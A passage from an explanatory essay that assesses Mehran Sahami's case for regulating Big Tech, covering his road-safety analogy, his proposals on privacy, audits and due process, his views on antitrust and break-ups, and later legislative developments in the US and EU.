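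In 2022, Sahami led a SXSW panel on whether people should fight for reform inside Big Tech or work for structural change from outside, according to the panel's description. Panelist Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. She had launched a public contest that rewarded people for finding bias in an algorithm, which Gizmodo called the first of its kind. So a specialist team inside a large platform could open some of its work to outside scrutiny.

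VentureBeat reported that Twitter laid off the entire team that November, soon after Elon Musk took over. Amnesty International USA (2022) said the company had reportedly also cut its human rights team. Chowdhury later told Wired (2023) that people mistook the scientific work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda".

Twitter was an extreme case, with a new owner and mass layoffs across the company. It shows how quickly an owner can undo reform from within, though not that such reform always fails. Making ethics everyone's job might have preserved more of the ethics work, but the remaining employees would still have answered to Musk.

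OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

Some young technologists wanted System Error to say more about corporate power. In October 2021, Reboot published a review by a former teaching assistant in Brown University's responsible computing program, who said they would gladly assign the book's chapters to computer science students. But the reviewer thought the book hardly discussed technology's environmental effects and underestimated how fiercely companies resist regulation. Earlier that year, Google had threatened to shut down its search engine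 in Australia over a proposed law, and Facebook had removed Australian news pages.

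## What regulation did Sahami want, and how well does his case hold up?

Sahami argued that people can't deal with Big Tech's harms individually, and he usually explained why by comparing technology with roads. He told College Board that the industry leaves each person only the decision of whether to use a product. People can delete Facebook if they dislike it, but anyone who stays has accepted terms of service that let the company do more or less what it wants.

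On *Tiny Spark* he pointed out that about a million people die on the world's roads each year. He said that telling worried people not to drive would be no answer, because driving has real value. Instead, lanes, traffic lights, speed bumps and rules make driving safer for everyone, and people still decide whether to drive and how much care to take. Reich made a similar point to Stanford HAI, saying that "delete Facebook" was like advising someone who complains about potholes to stop driving.

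On NPR, Sahami recommended checking the privacy settings in apps and browsers, though he said that "systematic problems" needed "systematic solutions". He also thought companies made such precautions too hard to take. In Stanford University's *We all have the power to shape the future of technology* (2021), he said that privacy settings shouldn't be "buried five screens down".

### How far the road comparison goes

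The comparison is strongest for people who never chose the risk. Sahami told Stanford University that people who avoid social media still feel the effects of the misinformation everyone else sees. They are like pedestrians, who can be hit by a car even if they have never driven. Sahami didn't draw that parallel, but it is a better reply to "delete Facebook" than the comparison to drivers, because someone who deletes the app is still exposed.

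The speed limit is also a useful comparison because it involves a trade-off between values. A lower limit saves lives but makes everyone's trips longer. Governments set limits and change them when voters object, and all three authors wanted roughly the same process for privacy and security.

But road deaths are easy to count, and almost everyone agrees that they are bad. A town can install a speed bump and compare injuries before and after. Harm to public debate is much harder to measure, as the mixed results of the feed experiments show. People also disagree about what counts as harm, since some voters may see legitimate doubt in a claim that others consider misinformation.

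Traffic lights also stop every driver, wherever they are going, but a rule against misinformation would need someone to judge what people say. The First Amendment sharply limits the US government's power to do that. So the comparison supports rules on privacy and automated decisions better than it supports rules on speech.

The analogy also has a smaller problem, which is that lanes and traffic lights mainly control drivers, who correspond to users, while Sahami mostly wanted to control the companies. Safety standards for car makers would have been a closer match. They also leave people free to drive, so his main point would still hold.

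### The rules he proposed

Sahami told College Board that the equivalents of lanes and stoplights would include "sensible privacy regulations" and ways to inspect algorithms. In an October 2021 opinion article for CNN, *Facebook isn't the only problem*, Reich, Sahami and Weinstein called self-regulation a dead end and listed more detailed measures for Congress.

| Measure | What it would involve | Who called for it |
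|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Companies explain in plain language what data they collect and ask for consent | Sahami; all three in the CNN article |
| Transparency | People can learn how programs make important decisions about them | Sahami; all three |
| Algorithmic audits | Checks for bias and other harm | Sahami; all three; Reich wanted independent auditors |
| Due process | A meaningful way to challenge a program's decision | Sahami |
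| Retraining | More resources for education and new skills as AI displaces workers | Sahami; Weinstein |
| Interoperability | New social networks can connect to a user's friends on existing ones | All three |
| Researcher access | Outside researchers can study platforms' data and ranking | All three |

Sahami put privacy law first partly because of scale. He told Stanford University that he might want to share something personal with friends, but once a large fraction of the planet can see such information about one another, all those people have lost their privacy. That makes privacy a social problem as well as an individual one, so individual consent may not be enough to protect it. For example, someone who agrees to share an address book also shares other people's phone numbers.

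Transparency, audits and due process overlap, but each does something the others can't. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a mortgage. If the bank has to tell her that a program made the decision and what data it used, she may notice a debt that isn't hers. If she also has a right to challenge the decision, she can make the bank correct the record and reconsider her application.

Neither step would reveal a pattern. The program might approve 80 percent of applicants from one district and 60 percent of equally qualified applicants from hers, and she wouldn't know, because she sees only her own case. An auditor with the records of thousands of applicants could find the gap, but the audit wouldn't show the bank that her file contains someone else's debt.

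To be useful to a rejected applicant, an explanation must cover the data, the main reasons for the decision and how she could get a different result. Publishing the inner workings of a "black box" won't help her. For the most complex systems, even the reasons given may be only approximate.

Disclosure also does little if it has no consequences. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told a Senate subcommittee that ethical principles and transparency without legal protections were "half-measures", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Sahami's call for due process partly addresses that criticism, since due process would let the applicant act on the information.

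Retraining doesn't fit the road comparison, because it compensates people for change instead of making technology safer. Sahami told The Innovator that AI would affect different workers unevenly, and that companies should plan new roles for their employees and tell them what skills they would need. This advice is sensible, but it depends on predicting which jobs will last long enough to be worth training for, and Sahami didn't explain how to do that.

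### Would these rules slow innovation?

Technology companies often object that regulation slows innovation. Sahami replied that regulation is not "some evil term" and that people would still choose their own apps within a safer system. His reply answers a worry about users' freedom but barely addresses what companies would stop building.

Weinstein answered the objection more directly. At the launch-week event, he said the objection amounted to rejecting the role of democracy, according to the Computer History Museum. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms, Privacy, and the Future of Tech Regulation in California* (2022) quotes him at a January 2022 panel calling it a "false narrative" that an innovative economy needs "zero regulation". His usual example was milk, which people can drink without getting sick because of rules they seldom think about.

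The milk example shows that markets can thrive under regulation, but not that any particular rule is worth its cost. A $200,000 audit would be trivial for Google but could put a start-up with six employees out of business, leaving Google with less competition. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by applying the strictest rules only to high-stakes uses such as lending and hiring. Sahami told The Innovator that the European Union's proposed AI Act sorted systems by risk in this way.

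In the same interview, he also said that society should sometimes curtail a technology whose negative effects could be too great, although this was hard because "tech runs faster than regulation". His example was quantum computing. If a quantum computer could break today's encryption before stronger encryption was in place, the disruption would be enormous, so people needed a plan before the machines were ready.

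This makes his position easier to defend, because he doesn't have to claim that regulation has no drawbacks. Marietje Schaake, who moderated the museum event, later put the point more bluntly on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn't*: "if innovation suffers but democracy wins, is that so bad?"

The objection still has political force. According to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told a privacy hearing in June 2026 that America was "competing with China to innovate", not with Europe to regulate. Weinstein had dismissed a similar argument in 2021, saying that warnings about losing to China dodged responsibility and that America should work with allies who shared its values. But he was answering people who wanted to leave Big Tech alone. Guthrie agreed that Congress had to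 protect people's data, so the dispute was over how strict the rules should be.

### Should the government break up Facebook?

When an audience member at the museum event asked whether governments should break up the big technology companies, Sahami said this was not a solution. According to the museum's recap, he thought breaking up Facebook would make misinformation worse, because it would spread through more small companies that were less equipped to deal with it.

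Larger networks do have an advantage here. Suppose a system for detecting hoaxes costs $50 million a year, however many people it protects. A network with 3 billion users would pay less than two cents per user. One with 30 million users would pay about $1.67 per user, and might decide to do without the system.

But a company that can deal with misinformation may not want to, and Sahami himself thought Facebook's executives had put revenue first. A large company's bad ranking decision can also reach billions of people at once. If ten smaller networks made different choices, some would probably be worse than Facebook, but their mistakes would reach fewer people and researchers could compare the networks.

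The claim also depends on how the government splits a company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was suing Facebook at the time to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Undoing them would have left a few very large companies, each able to pay for serious moderation. Sahami's objection is stronger against splitting Facebook's main network into many pieces.

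It is also hard to reconcile with the CNN article he signed a month later. Reich and colleagues wanted interoperability so that new competitors could challenge Facebook. Most of those competitors would start small, so they would have the weakness Sahami attributed to the fragments of a broken-up Facebook. Both positions can hold if interoperability adds competitors while leaving Facebook's existing moderation intact, but the article doesn't discuss the problem.

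The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubted break-ups for a different reason, saying on Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn’t* (2020) that the companies might "simply re-form again". That may be a stronger objection for social networks, since people want to be where their friends are, and it doesn't depend on Facebook being good at moderation. By contrast, in a clip played on WNYC's *Facebook Whistleblower Senate Hearing Recap*, the NAACP's president, Derrick Johnson, called for antitrust action, arguing that Facebook was too big a company to be spreading such harm.

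### What happened at Microsoft

Sahami thought more government scrutiny could increase competition without a break-up, because companies would change their behavior. He said Microsoft did so when it faced an antitrust suit. The US government brought that case in 1998, as Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2021) recounts in a conversation with people from both sides.

The case led to legal restrictions on Microsoft as well as scrutiny. In 2000 a trial judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court overturned the order the next year but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Microsoft then agreed to a settlement that limited its contracts with computer makers and required it to share technical information with other software companies.

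Microsoft is a good example of a company that changed without being broken up, but some of the change was compulsory, and it came after a real threat of a break-up. If regulators had ruled out a break-up from the start, Microsoft might have conceded less. The lawsuit's effect is also hard to separate from that of the internet, which was making Windows less central to computing anyway.

Reich spoke more favorably of antitrust, telling Stanford HAI that antitrust actions "can help check the concentrated power of Big Tech". This doesn't contradict Sahami, whose own example was an antitrust suit. Antitrust covers many remedies short of a break-up, and Reich did not call for breaking up any company in that interview.

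Later cases against Google have moved in the direction Sahami preferred. By June 2025, two federal judges had found that Google illegally abused monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, as former antitrust official Bill Baer explained on a Brookings podcast (2025). In September 2025, the judge in the search case, Amit Mehta, declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026.

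The government did worse against Meta. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling let Meta keep Instagram and WhatsApp, but it concerned competition, not misinformation, so it is no evidence for Sahami's prediction about what a break-up would do.

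### Can politicians do the job?

Everything Sahami proposed depends on legislators who understand the problem and can agree on what to do. Levin-Areddy and Quirk spent the last 13 minutes of their *Uncertain Things* episode debating with the authors whether politicians can be trusted to regulate technology. The episode's notes don't attribute the replies to individual speakers.

Weinstein gave the fullest answer in the written record, and he conceded a good deal. At the museum event, he said the system was "failing by choice" because the federal government had let its technical expertise erode and now relied on experts supplied by lobbyists. He told College Board that the government needed to rebuild that expertise in the civil service, elected officials' offices and the executive branch.

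Reich argued in The Browser that critics expect the wrong thing of democracy. In his view, citizens don't agree on a single goal, so government can't optimize for one and should instead provide fair treatment and guardrails against the worst outcomes. But government needs competent people to design even those guardrails, and Weinstein's account suggests that it may not have enough of them today. Rebuilding that expertise would take years, during which companies would keep supplying much of it.

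Sahami wanted to begin with easier laws. He told College Board that privacy was among the "low-hanging fruit", and that privacy laws and retraining would probably win support from both parties. Passing them would also show that democracy could handle harder problems. He didn't say much about why the parties would agree, but the CNN article suggests a reason. On misinformation, Democrats worried about falsehoods and Republicans about censorship of right-wing voices. Telling people how algorithms make important decisions about them did not require either party to compromise on speech.

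### What Congress did about privacy

For a while Sahami seemed to be right. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, according to the podcast Technically Optimistic. The act would have created the national privacy standard the authors wanted, but the full House never voted on it.

Four years later, Congress was still debating a federal privacy standard. In June 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act, and Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* described a federal standard as "long-elusive." The bill's supporters said at the hearing that 22 states had passed privacy laws, and the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses struggled with the differences between them. Opponents said the bill would weaken stronger state laws and favor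 companies over consumers, IANS and Law360 reported.

There were 49 federal privacy bills by September, according to *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance firm Captain Compliance. The number suggests that lawmakers are very interested in regulating privacy but largely disagree on a single law.

Sahami was therefore right that both parties would support privacy legislation in principle, but wrong to think this made it easy. A legislator can favor privacy and still vote against a bill because it overrides a better law in their own state, or because it does too little to enforce people's rights. Those details determine how much a law will cost companies, so they attract the lobbying that Weinstein described.

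Even protecting children online has divided Congress. In June 2026 the House passed a bill on children's online privacy and safety, but key senators opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold large companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. In August a Senate committee prepared to vote on four bills on children's safety and related subjects. In *Tomorrow’s U.S. Senate Vote*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, McKinney (2026) criticized the bills as censorship and an invasion of privacy. A rule meant to protect children can require websites to check every user's age, which means collecting more personal data.

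### States and Europe

Some of Sahami's proposals have made more progress outside Congress. California voters created a privacy agency in 2020. By January 2022, according to Stanford HAI, it was writing rules to let people opt out of automated decisions and learn the logic behind them. The state approved final rules in September 2025. From January 2027, businesses that use automated systems for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

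The European Union went further with its proposed AI Act, which Sahami told The Innovator would require companies to tell people when AI makes decisions about them, what information it used and how they could challenge the result. Under the version adopted in 2024, people can ask for an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them, which is close to what he meant by due process.

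The Act takes effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment, began in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models followed that August. The main rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and lending, were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for hiring and lending, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.
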